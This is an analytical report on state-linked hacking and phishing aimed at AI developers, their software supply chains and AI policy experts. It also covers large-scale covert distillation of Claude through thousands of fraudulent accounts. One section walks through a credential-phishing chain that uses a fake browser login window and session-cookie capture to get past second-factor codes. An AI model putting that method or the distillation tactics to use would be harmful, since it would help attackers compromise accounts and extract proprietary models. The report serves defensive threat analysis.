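In 2023, journalists were already stating the attribution more strongly than Cisco Talos had. Cisco Talos's low-confidence judgement of 30 November was about the attackers' language. The Record's *Suspected China-based hackers target Uzbekistan gov’t and South Koreans, Cisco says* made it a claim about their location. On 4 December, Daryo's *China-linked hackers target Uzbekistan and South Korea with SugarGh0st malware, Cisco reveals* (2023) also dropped "suspected". Cisco Talos was partly to blame, because a heading in its own post referred to a "Suspected Chinese Actor". The following June, The Hacker News (2024) put "Chinese Hackers"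 in the headline of an article that called the group "Chinese-speaking".

Within a week, OpenAI's disclosure was also being repeated with less caution. On 9 October 2024 OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based". Fiegerman's Bloomberg story that day mentioned "apparent ties to China" in the text but had "China-Linked" in the headline. On 14 October The Washington Times (2024) referred in its own words to "China-based cyberattackers" and included "suspected" only in a later quotation from OpenAI. Two days after that, *Chinese Threat Actor Targets OpenAI With Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Sjouwerman, 2024), a blog post from the security training company KnowBe4, said OpenAI had disclosed attacks by a "suspected Chinese state-sponsored threat actor". OpenAI had not said that the group was state-sponsored, and Sjouwerman cited no other source.

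OpenAI also changed the case study's title, from "SweetSpecter" in the original report to "SweetSpecter: China-linked cyber activity" when it republished the case study as a web page. "China-linked" is hard to fault because it could refer to the operators' language, location or employer. Many readers will probably take it to mean the employer, the claim with the least published evidence.

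## What do AI developers' threat reports say about attacks on their own staff?

AI developers' threat reports contain very little about attacks on their own staff. Three reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published between October 2024 and September 2026 contain 60 case studies, 11 of them about hacking. One of the 11, the SweetSpecter case, describes an attempt on the developer's own employees. OpenAI also mentioned spear phishing of its staff in a March 2025 security post, but gave almost no detail.

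The number of reported attacks on staff would probably be low even if such attacks were common. The reports cover misuse of the companies' models, so an attack on staff is usually included only if the attackers also used the model.

### The reports side by side

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025, when it released *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had reported over 40 networks that broke its usage policies. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The table compares three of these reports and also includes OpenAI's March 2025 post, *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

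| Developer and date | Period covered | Case studies | About hacking | Attempts on own staff | Detail given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | "Recent months" | 11 | 3 | 1 | Actor: SweetSpecter. Date: tip received in May 2024. Recipients: "a small number" of employees. Method: emailed malware. Outcome: blocked. |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Not stated | Not a threat report | – | 1 mention, perhaps of the same emails | Method: spear phishing. No actor, date, number of recipients or outcome. |
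| OpenAI, October 2025 | The past quarter | 7 | 3 | None in the hacking cases | – |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 42 | 5 | None | – |

Cases vary widely in size. One of Anthropic's involves a single person who had Claude write Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50. Another involves an operation by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, with over 151 million exchanges with Claude. The total of 42 counts each heading as one case, including one heading that covers two companies. The exception is Anthropic's five biology cases, which are counted as Anthropic numbers them, although two share a heading.

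The hacking column follows the companies' own headings, so it slightly undercounts hacking. For example, Anthropic uses the heading "surveillance" for the case of an Iranian who built malware and fake login pages, because the targets were people in Iran.

### Who the hackers were after

AI developers are rarely among the targets in the hacking cases. OpenAI's other two hacking cases from October 2024 involve CyberAv3ngers, a group that asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment, and STORM-0817, which used it to debug code.

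A year later OpenAI described three more. One involved a Russian-speaking malware developer with apparent links to criminal groups. Another involved Korean-language accounts that overlapped with activity the security company Trellix had tied to spear phishing of South Korean diplomatic missions. The third was the Chinese-language cluster that overlapped with UNK_DROPPITCH. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

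The targets in that last list are fairly closely related to AI, since many AI researchers work at universities and AI developers need advanced chips. But OpenAI does not mention an AI company among the targets.

The same operators looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI model, to automate more of their work. OpenAI thought they were exploring a way to analyse web pages, compile a list of email targets, and generate content likely to interest each person, but it couldn't confirm whether they went ahead. With a tool like this, an attacker could write tailored emails to everyone named on a company's research papers with little effort. A well-tailored email would then be weaker evidence that someone had put much effort into targeting the recipient.

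Anthropic describes a wider range of hackers:

- The Russian espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data from companies and demanded payment.
- A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in the city of Changsha, went after about 50 organisations.
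- A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks.
- A Russian-speaking criminal moved from hotel booking platforms to AI companies.

The first and third cases are the most relevant, because Anthropic connects the Russian operator to the Russian state and calls the Changsha group's work espionage. Neither case includes a reported attempt on an AI developer's staff. The Russian operator seemed particularly interested in AI vision technology and stole the software for a drone's vision system, but it took this from companies that supply drones.

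Anthropic lists the Changsha group's targets by sector without naming the companies. Technology is one of the sectors, so an AI developer could have been among the targets. But Anthropic attributes the group's access to software flaws, exposed management consoles, and weak or stolen passwords, and doesn't mention phishing.

### The criminal who wanted an unreleased model

The closest case to an attack on Anthropic itself involves a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020. The criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. In the documented break-in, the criminal got into an outside AI vendor through an automated testing system.

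Anthropic says the actor pursued the unreleased model in more than a dozen ways, all of which failed, but does not list them. Writing to an Anthropic employee would be an obvious method to try, and the actor had suitable tools. It had run fake identity-verification pages that relayed the real check and captured the victim's session. Anthropic does not report that anyone used these pages against its staff. The actor's motive was money, so even a phishing email from it would not count as state-linked.

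Anthropic also says that neither the actor nor the ShinyHunters affiliates ever compromised Anthropic's systems. These statements don't rule out failed phishing emails, even a large number of them.

### How a case gets into a threat report

OpenAI counts networks that violated its usage policies, so its count would leave out someone who emails malware to its staff without ever opening a ChatGPT account. Anthropic similarly says its report covers operations in which people tried to use Claude for malicious activity.

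The format of OpenAI's case studies reflects this purpose. OpenAI adapted a framework from the research company Graphika that divides an operation into actor, behaviour and content, but replaced "content" with "completions", meaning the model's output. The emails to OpenAI's staff appear under "behaviour", and the completions come from the linked ChatGPT accounts. The completions section would have been empty if SweetSpecter had never used ChatGPT.

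In that case OpenAI might well have published nothing about the emails. Proofpoint's post about an unnamed American AI organisation would still have been public, but without confirmation from the company.

The people who write these reports may also not be the people who see attacks on staff. OpenAI, which sees attackers through their use of ChatGPT, says it most often observes them at an intermediate stage, when they have email accounts but have not yet sent out their malware. An email to an employee arrives later, through the company's mail system, which its security team handles. The stated job of Anthropic's threat intelligence team is to investigate misuse of Claude. Outsiders don't know how much either company's security team passes on to the report writers.

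Both companies also select their cases. OpenAI called its October 2024 case studies a sample, and Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and novel. A crude email that a filter stops is unlikely to be notable or novel. SweetSpecter's emails were not especially novel, but OpenAI could also report on a set of associated ChatGPT accounts. It used the emails to make the point that AI companies can themselves be targets, which was the last of the five main findings in its summary.

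Publication delay is another reason for caution. OpenAI published the SweetSpecter case about five months after the tip. With a similar delay, an attempt on Anthropic's staff in the summer of 2026 would not appear in the September report but might appear in a later one.

Anthropic's zero therefore means "not reported" and does not establish that nobody tried. It would be a mistake to infer that attackers prefer OpenAI.

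The zero is weak evidence that Anthropic caught no state-linked group both using Claude and phishing its employees in those nine months. Anthropic devoted a section to attacks on the AI supply chain and described a criminal's failed attempts to reach its own unreleased model, so it had a natural place to report such a group and apparently no general objection to discussing failed attempts. The zero is not evidence about attackers who used another company's model, used no model, or went unnoticed.

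### OpenAI's statement of March 2025

OpenAI's post of 26 March 2025 is mainly about its security grants, bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) and other security work. OpenAI briefly mentions a recent spear-phishing campaign against its employees as an example of a threat whose methods it tells other AI labs about.

It does not say who sent the messages, when they arrived, how many people received them or whether anyone fell for them. It does give figures for the grants programme, which had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects.

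OpenAI may have meant a second campaign, but it seems somewhat more likely that it meant the SweetSpecter emails. The word "recent" slightly favours a second campaign, because the SweetSpecter emails were more than ten months old by then. However, OpenAI had disclosed them only about five months earlier, and someone who needed an example for a public post would naturally choose one that was already public. Either way, the statement can't be counted as a separate attempt because it gives no date or actor.

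The remark about sharing is more informative because it suggests that security teams at other AI companies know things about attacks on OpenAI's staff that the public doesn't. A month earlier, OpenAI had made a general case for sharing in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), arguing that an AI company's findings are particularly valuable when hosting companies, software developers, social media platforms and independent researchers also receive them.

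OpenAI has shared a lead with Anthropic in at least one public case. It told Anthropic about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being removed, and the tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweet-writer. That was an influence operation, and the tip became public because Anthropic published the case. A warning about a phishing campaign could stay private indefinitely if the company that received it found nothing on its own systems.

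### Risk reports and security posts

Developers also publish general documents about their safety and security, which might be a more natural place to disclose attacks on staff because they aren't limited to misuse of a model.

The most relevant report is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. It is the first under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic organises the report around four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research that moves too fast, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons work. Outside these four, the report treats theft of Anthropic's models as something to prevent, because a thief could use a stolen model without the company's safeguards.

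The executive summary lists controls against model weight theft among the protections for Anthropic's more capable models, but it mentions no attempted attacks on employees. The table of contents lists appendices on security monitoring and model weight security. Anthropic has redacted the appendix just before the one on model weight security, including its title, so outside readers can't tell whether it concerns attacks on the company.

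Information about real attempts would be useful in such a report, because the chance that someone steals a model depends on how often and how hard people try as well as on how good the defences are. Readers who see only a description of the defences have to guess how frequent and serious the attempts are.

System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, are less likely to cover attacks on staff. Anthropic describes its own as assessments of a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. A phishing email to an employee would have little bearing on such an assessment unless the attacker was after that model.

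Brockman's *The Defender's Window* also describes OpenAI's strategy for protecting itself, which has four pillars. The first is to have OpenAI's models check changes to its code, find vulnerabilities and help developers fix them before release. The post's stated purpose is to help other companies copy the approach, and this description is useful for that. But SweetSpecter was counting on an employee opening a malicious attachment, which better code at OpenAI would not stop.

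### Developers elsewhere, and the large technology companies

Chinese developers have also reported attacks. The best-known notice is DeepSeek's announcement in January 2025 that it was dealing with attacks on its online service. Such an attack can lock out customers without anyone contacting an employee, so the notice does not belong in a count of phishing attempts.

American threat reports are unlikely to fill this gap. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and six other Chinese AI companies of training their models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic learned a good deal about these companies from their use of Claude, but that use would not normally reveal who was emailing their staff.

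The Changsha group looked for weaknesses in more than a dozen Chinese companies, and Anthropic found that the group carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. A Chinese AI developer could face hackers from its own country as well as foreign intelligence services. If it published nothing about attacks on its staff, there would be good reason, as with Anthropic, to treat that as an absence of reports rather than evidence that no attacks occurred.

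Attacks on AI staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta can be hard to find in published reports, because AI researchers are a small part of each company's large workforce. If someone sent malware to a Google employee who trains models, Google could reasonably describe it as an attack on Google and never mention AI. A reader looking for attacks on "AI companies" would then miss it, even if Google had published a full account.

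AI developers' published threat research also covers much more than attacks on their own staff. Anthropic cites two examples from 2026: a Google report on distillation and Microsoft's analysis of malware that attackers delivered through hotel Wi-Fi. The hotel Wi-Fi method would work on a travelling AI researcher as well as on anyone else, but the targets Anthropic identified were people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

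### What outsiders can check

These publications establish one attempted attack on an AI developer's staff, and the March 2025 statement leaves open whether there was a second. Only the first is attributed to a named actor, and it is the only one outsiders can check at all.

Outsiders can verify OpenAI's account mainly because Proofpoint saw the messages independently and published the addresses of the servers involved. The account itself names the malware and the attachment, but gives no server address or digital fingerprint of the file, which other companies could have looked for in their own records. Developers sometimes publish such details. In a case about fake dating apps, Anthropic lists the operators' web domains, an internet address and the names of the app packages.

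Proofpoint's evidence covers what the senders did, but OpenAI's own statements are still the only source for what happened inside the company, including how many employees were targeted and whether the filters worked.

Someone searching for disclosures could also easily count this one attempt several times, because four publications are about the same emails. OpenAI's separate web page on SweetSpecter is dated 1 October 2024, and OpenAI announced the full report on 9 October. Fortune (2024) covered the announcement the same day and said the emails had arrived "earlier this year". Proofpoint's post from May does not name OpenAI, so it can look like a case involving another company.

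## Which state-linked intrusions have reached AI developers by other routes?

State-linked hackers have broken into at least two AI developers, with no published evidence that they phished staff to do it. A Russian group read Microsoft employees' email starting in late 2023, and malware from a North Korean group ran inside OpenAI in March 2026. The North Korean group later added malware to Mastra, a set of free tools for building AI applications. There is little sign that the attackers chose any of the three for its work on AI.

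| Victim and date | Attributed to | Route | What the attackers reached | Apparent aim | Chosen for its AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from November 2023 | Russia | Guessed password on an old test account | Staff email, then some source code and internal systems | At first, information about the hackers themselves | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | North Korea | Malware in axios, a shared software package | An automated job for signing Mac apps | Probably cryptocurrency | Almost certainly not |
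| Mastra, June 2026 | North Korea | Takeover of a maintainer's account, reportedly by phishing | More than 140 software packages and the computers that installed them | Probably cryptocurrency | Possible, but unlikely |

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. A week later, Microsoft (2024) identified the intruders as Midnight Blizzard, which it describes as a Russian state-sponsored group. It gave no evidence or confidence level for this attribution. *Mitigating the Significant Risk From Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System* (2024), an April directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the same description.

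In late November 2023, the attackers broke into an old test account by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They then used the account's permissions to open a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and people in cybersecurity and legal roles. The group reached these staff accounts without having to deceive any of the people who used them.

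The breach was more extensive than Microsoft first reported. In March, Microsoft (2024) said the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. CISA found that the stolen email included correspondence with federal agencies. ITPro's *Microsoft confirms customer emails were accessed during Midnight Blizzard breach* reports that Microsoft later warned customers that the hackers had also accessed some of their emails.

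It is hard to tell from Microsoft's statements whether the group reached anything related to AI. In January, Microsoft said it had no evidence of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Less than two months later, it reported that the intruders had accessed some source code. It didn't say which repositories, and some could have contained AI code. In the March update, Microsoft gave a new assurance about customer-facing systems but didn't mention AI systems, so its assurance about AI systems dates from a week after it detected the intrusion.

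The evidence about motive is clearer. Microsoft's investigation indicated that the intruders were initially looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft tracks state hackers, and a group that learns what Microsoft knows about it can change its methods. The group later tried to use passwords and other secrets from the stolen mail, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft, which suggests it also wanted a way into other organisations. A Russian intelligence service would have had good reasons to break into Microsoft even if the company did not develop AI.

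The group has since shown signs of interest in some kinds of AI. Anthropic says its attribution of the Russian operator in its September 2026 report is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard. The operator spent several days reverse-engineering stolen drone vision software, and recovered a list of the system's hardware parts, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. But this looks like interest in a military component for the war in Ukraine, and it came at least two years after the Microsoft intrusion began, so it isn't good evidence that the same people were looking for language model research in 2023.

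### The axios compromise

Programmers build much of their software from free packages. They download these from public collections such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, and installing one package often installs others. Someone who takes over a popular package can run code on the computers of people who install or update it, without knowing who those people are. This is called a supply-chain attack.

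The axios package, which is unrelated to the news site Axios, helps programs exchange data over the web. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, a Google analysis, that axios typically has more than 100 million downloads a week. They found that an attacker took over a maintainer's account and, between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026, released two versions of axios that depended on a malicious second package.

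The axios code itself did not change. As soon as the second package was installed, it ran a script, downloaded a remote access trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux, and tried to delete its traces. An employee didn't have to open an attachment, and a computer that updated its packages automatically could install the trojan.

Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea. The trojan was an updated version of one the group had used before, and it identified itself to the control server in the same uncommon way. Google also found a connection to that server from a VPN node the group had previously used. Microsoft (2026) separately attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group that overlaps with UNC1069.

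This attribution is firmer than SweetSpecter's because two companies with their own telemetry blamed overlapping groups, and both named North Korea. In their posts, though, the companies mainly explain why they think this group attacked axios, and they treat its connection to North Korea as established. A reader who doubts that connection would have to look at their earlier research.

### What happened at OpenAI

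OpenAI confirmed on 10 April, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that an automated job it used to sign its Mac apps had downloaded and run one of the malicious versions of Axios. The job had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker with a copy of the certificate could have made malware look like a genuine version of ChatGPT.

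OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job got access to the certificate. It still treated the certificate as compromised. It hired an outside forensics firm, issued new versions of its Mac apps with a new certificate, and gave users until 8 May to update.

OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The malware did run in the signing job, so the statement about systems presumably means that OpenAI found no sign of the attackers getting any further.

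The root cause was a configuration mistake. The job used a label that could point to different versions of a component over time instead of specifying an exact version, and it didn't impose a waiting period on newly released packages. Anyone with a similar configuration could have had the same problem, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many organisations affected.

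The attackers probably weren't targeting OpenAI in particular, because they put malware into software used all over the world, where security companies were likely to notice it quickly. Microsoft says that the group mainly wants to steal cryptocurrency wallets, and that the technology it looks for is also related to cryptocurrency and blockchains. OpenAI doesn't name the attackers, and nothing in its account suggests that they knew they had reached an AI developer.

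### An attack on tools for building AI applications

The attack on Mastra is more clearly related to AI. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes Mastra as a widely adopted framework for building AI applications, with more than 28 million package downloads a month. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence, citing servers and methods that matched the group's earlier operations.

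The attackers again relied on a second package. On 16 June they published a harmless imitation of dayjs, a popular tool for handling dates. About 18 hours later they released a malicious version, and within 20 minutes they had begun publishing more than 140 Mastra packages that depended on it. Starting with a harmless version, as the group had also done with axios, gave the imitation a short history and made it look less suspicious.

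To do this, the attackers needed an account with permission to publish Mastra's packages. Microsoft reports that they took over one maintainer's account but doesn't explain how. RH-ISAC's *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised Through Maintainer Phishing Attack* (2026), an alert from an information-sharing group for retailers and hotels, attributes the takeover to phishing, citing a report in The Hacker News.

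If that is right, state-linked hackers successfully phished someone responsible for AI software, which would make this the most similar of these cases to the SweetSpecter emails. But Mastra is a toolkit for building applications, so its maintainers may have no access to model weights or training methods. Neither Microsoft nor RH-ISAC says whether the maintainer was a company employee.

The malware suggests that the attackers wanted money. It checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and copied the user's browsing history. The group may still have thought that people who build AI applications would make good victims. Anthropic reports that criminals steal the keys that give programs access to AI models, then sell them or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, but Microsoft doesn't list such keys among the data the malware collected. The same group had attacked axios,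 which has no particular connection to AI, so Mastra's popularity is probably enough to explain why the group chose it.

An opportunistic attack can later become a targeted one. The Mastra malware sent its operators details of each infected computer and waited for instructions, so they could choose afterwards which victims to pursue further. Microsoft saw the group install another backdoor on what Microsoft called high-value targets. The axios trojan also reported back and checked for commands every minute. A group that gained access to an AI developer this way could have stayed to look for research or sold the access. There is no published evidence that either happened at OpenAI.

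Criminals seem to have got further into OpenAI by the same route. On 11 May 2026 a group called TeamPCP compromised packages from TanStack, a toolkit for web applications. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI said they did not compromise user data, production systems or intellectual property, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026).

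Google connects TeamPCP with extortion and doesn't link it to a government, so the TanStack case doesn't count as state-linked. The TanStack malware reached employees' own computers, which the axios malware isn't known to have done, but that doesn't show that a state was involved.

### Workers with false identities

Some North Koreans apply for remote jobs under false names. A company that hires one provides an account and access to internal systems, so the worker may not need phishing or malware. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes such workers using Claude to get and keep jobs at other companies. Anthropic attributed this activity to North Korea, but it was reporting misuse of Claude, and the report doesn't establish that any of the workers applied to Anthropic.

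Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly reported finding a state-linked false applicant among its applicants or staff. At a larger technology company, a false applicant would be weak evidence of interest in AI unless the company said which job the person applied for.

Even a confirmed case at an AI developer might have little to do with AI, because the industry's high salaries are enough to attract someone looking for wages. It would still be a serious security problem, since that worker could receive new instructions later.

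### Alibaba and distillation

The biggest numbers in AI developers' accusations against Chinese companies come from distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to generate nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second.

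Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The operators turned the results into training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. Collecting the reasoning too can be more useful than collecting answers alone, because the new model can learn from the steps as well as the conclusion.

Anthropic had given a lower figure in June. In a letter reported by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*), it counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, the operators must have made over 120 million more exchanges by the end of July, or more than 2 million a day. That is plausible given the reported peak, but Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed in June. It didn't publish the size of the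 second pool, which might explain why the September report mentions far fewer accounts. Outsiders can't settle this without Anthropic's records.

The campaign was costly and went on for months, and the operators came back after Anthropic banned their accounts. They used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. They also needed engineers to turn the output into training data.

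But distillation works through the ordinary service, and Anthropic doesn't report that the operators entered a staff account or copied any model weights. Opening accounts under false identities deceives the company about who its customers are, but doesn't involve taking over employees' accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) also distinguishes using fake accounts from stealing servers, and notes that current American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service and said such conduct undermined export controls, according to Fortune (2026).

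Some press coverage makes the difference harder to see. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes the accusation as one of "corporate espionage", a term that could easily suggest hacked computers or a bribed employee.

These campaigns overlap somewhat with ordinary hacking. Anthropic says the proxy services behind them often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Some of those keys could have come from phishing, but the victims would have been Anthropic's customers.

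Distillation could make phishing of AI staff more or less likely. A company that can learn a lot from Claude's answers has less need to break into an employee's mailbox. But distillation doesn't provide the weights or the original training recipe, and the scale of these campaigns is good evidence of how much some Chinese companies want to catch up. Neither argument is direct evidence of phishing.

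### The replies from China

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published on 25 June in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not yet responded to a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, as saying that the accusations reflected American anxiety about losing technological dominance and that distillation was common throughout the industry.

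Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate training method. It objects to covert, large-scale use of its models without permission, so Tian's point doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts. Tian may also have had some sympathy for the accused companies, and Anthropic included SenseTime among them in September. He could still be right about American motives, since Anthropic does have a commercial interest in slowing its competitors.

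### Why a company's conduct is not by itself a state's

Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns to particular Chinese companies with high confidence, but doesn't claim in its September account that the Chinese government ordered them. Alibaba already had a good commercial reason to distill Claude, because a better Qwen model would help it compete.

Kundu reports that Anthropic's June letter accused the Chinese government of complicity. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes the letter without mentioning that accusation, but quotes Anthropic's warning that distillation turns American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". The warning is about who benefits, and a government can benefit from distillation it didn't order or know about.

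Alibaba's relationship with the Chinese government is in dispute. The Free Press Journal reports that the Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba sued over the listing on 23 June. Even if the Pentagon is right about Alibaba's ties to the military, the listing doesn't establish who decided to distill Claude, because a large company can work for the military in one part of its business and pursue its own commercial interests in another.

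Some of Anthropic's findings make close state direction look unlikely, at least for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Both companies secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. A Moonshot user whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military submitted surveillance data from a network that included cameras outside military facilities. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. A government directing these operations would hardly have wanted its police and military data to reach an American company.

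The Chinese government could still have encouraged distillation in general, or received some of the results, without supervising how companies did it. Evidence of an order, a contract or government funding for the campaigns would greatly strengthen the case for a state link.

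## Which people outside the AI companies have state-linked phishers approached about AI?

State-linked phishers have approached American experts on AI policy and people who work in or follow Taiwan's chip industry. Proofpoint is the main source for both. In 2026 it reported that TA419, a China-aligned group, had posed as prominent people to reach these policy experts. A year earlier it had described three groups that phished the chip industry within four months. The chip emails were about jobs, investment and account security rather than AI, but they are relevant because AI developers depend on advanced chips.

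### TA419's emails to policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 1 October, describes several TA419 campaigns from July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the group began on 8 July by posing as Lynne Edwards Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It then posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Some emails invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for contributions to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

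Proofpoint counted fewer than 10 targets in the campaign, at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Proofpoint did not name the targets but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy.

Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. Engler said he received an invitation, apparently from Parker, to join a new AI policy project. It seemed slightly off to him, and after checking with others in the field he realised someone was impersonating her. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

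### Anthropic's name was the disguise

TA419 had used a similar approach in February 2026, posing as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". Help Net Security explains that this referred to the debate over the American military's use of Anthropic's models. The analyst could easily have expected Anthropic to want outside opinions on that debate.

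The February email reportedly targeted a policy analyst, not Anthropic's staff. TA419 didn't need access to Anthropic to pose as an employee, since the names of senior staff are often public, and none of the reports says that the message came from a real Anthropic account. The email is therefore evidence that TA419 thought Anthropic's name would impress a policy analyst, but not that the group tried to break into the company.

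TA419 chose the recipient and a subject that suited the recipient's work, so its approach also differs from the bulk phishing that criminals send under AI brand names.

*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) says the phishing recipients were AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms, although it opens by saying that Chinese government-backed groups allegedly targeted AI companies. Someone who counted attacks on AI developers from headlines would wrongly include this one.

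The campaign could still put AI companies at risk. A policy analyst's mailbox may contain correspondence with the companies' staff, and an attacker who took it over could write to those staff from an address they already trusted. No published evidence shows that TA419 did this.

### From a harmless email to a stolen session

TA419's first email only proposed working together and contained no malicious link, so a mail filter had little to detect. The group sent a link only if the recipient replied. SweetSpecter had attached its malware to its first email.

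Help Net Security describes what the link did:

1. It led to a domain that TA419 controlled. The visitor saw a fake loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, while the page ran a Cloudflare check. Such checks are meant to tell people from automated programs, so this one probably also kept out some security scanners.
2. The visitor then arrived at a second domain, which showed what looked like a OneDrive folder containing relevant documents.
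3. Clicking on a document, or on the prompt to sign in, opened what looked like a separate Chrome login window. In fact, an open-source tool called Frameless BitB had drawn the window inside the page.
4. The page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real login servers.
5. When the login succeeded, the page was designed to capture the session cookies, which would have given TA419 access to the account.

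The common advice to check the address before entering a password does not work against the fake window, because the attackers can draw any address they like in it.

Since this was adversary-in-the-middle phishing, a second-factor code didn't protect the victim. The login also passed conditional access checks, the organisation's own rules about who can log in and how. TA419 had added a script that showed its operators the victim's progress live and submitted one-time codes as soon as they worked. The script also accepted Microsoft's offer to keep the user signed in, presumably so the stolen session would last longer.

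Proofpoint recommended passkeys, according to ITPro. A passkey replaces the password with a secret that the victim's device will use only on the real site's address, so the defence works even if the recipient doesn't notice that a login window is fake.

Reuters and Help Net Security don't say whether TA419 got into any of the experts' accounts. Engler recognized the deception, but the outcome for most of the other targets isn't public. Proofpoint may not know either, because an email-filtering company doesn't necessarily see what a recipient later types into a web page.

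### Why Proofpoint calls the group China-aligned

According to The Straits Times, Proofpoint based its attribution on the types of malware and internet infrastructure TA419 used, and on the group's choice of targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence.

Press coverage leaves it unclear whether the July campaign used malware. Help Net Security and ITPro describe the campaign as an attempt to steal logins and don't mention malware. Stan (2026) writes in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that later messages either carried malicious files or tried to obtain passwords. The group may have used both methods in July, or the malware may come from its other campaigns.

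Some of TA419's reported infrastructure isn't distinctive. The group typically registered its domains through NameSilo and hid the servers behind Cloudflare, and both companies have many ordinary customers. The domain names reveal more. Some imitated the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, while another imitated the official website of Japan's defence minister, Shinjirō Koizumi. China has an obvious interest in all three. But the names are mostly further evidence about the group's targets, so they add less to the case for a link to China than independent technical evidence would.

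Neither TA419's permanent number nor the provisional UNK_ prefix implies government backing. "China-aligned" is less specific than "Chinese spies", the phrase in Help Net Security's headline. The coverage does not connect TA419 to a particular agency or contractor.

The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### AI as one policy subject among several

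ITPro reports that TA419 had been phishing people at American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, before it turned to AI policy experts. The group had shown a consistent interest in defence, national security, energy and foreign policy. Mark Kelly, a threat analyst at Proofpoint, described the emails to AI policy experts as an extension of that remit "rather than a departure from it".

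This seems right, because AI had become part of the foreign policy and military questions the group already followed, and export controls concern trade and security as much as AI.

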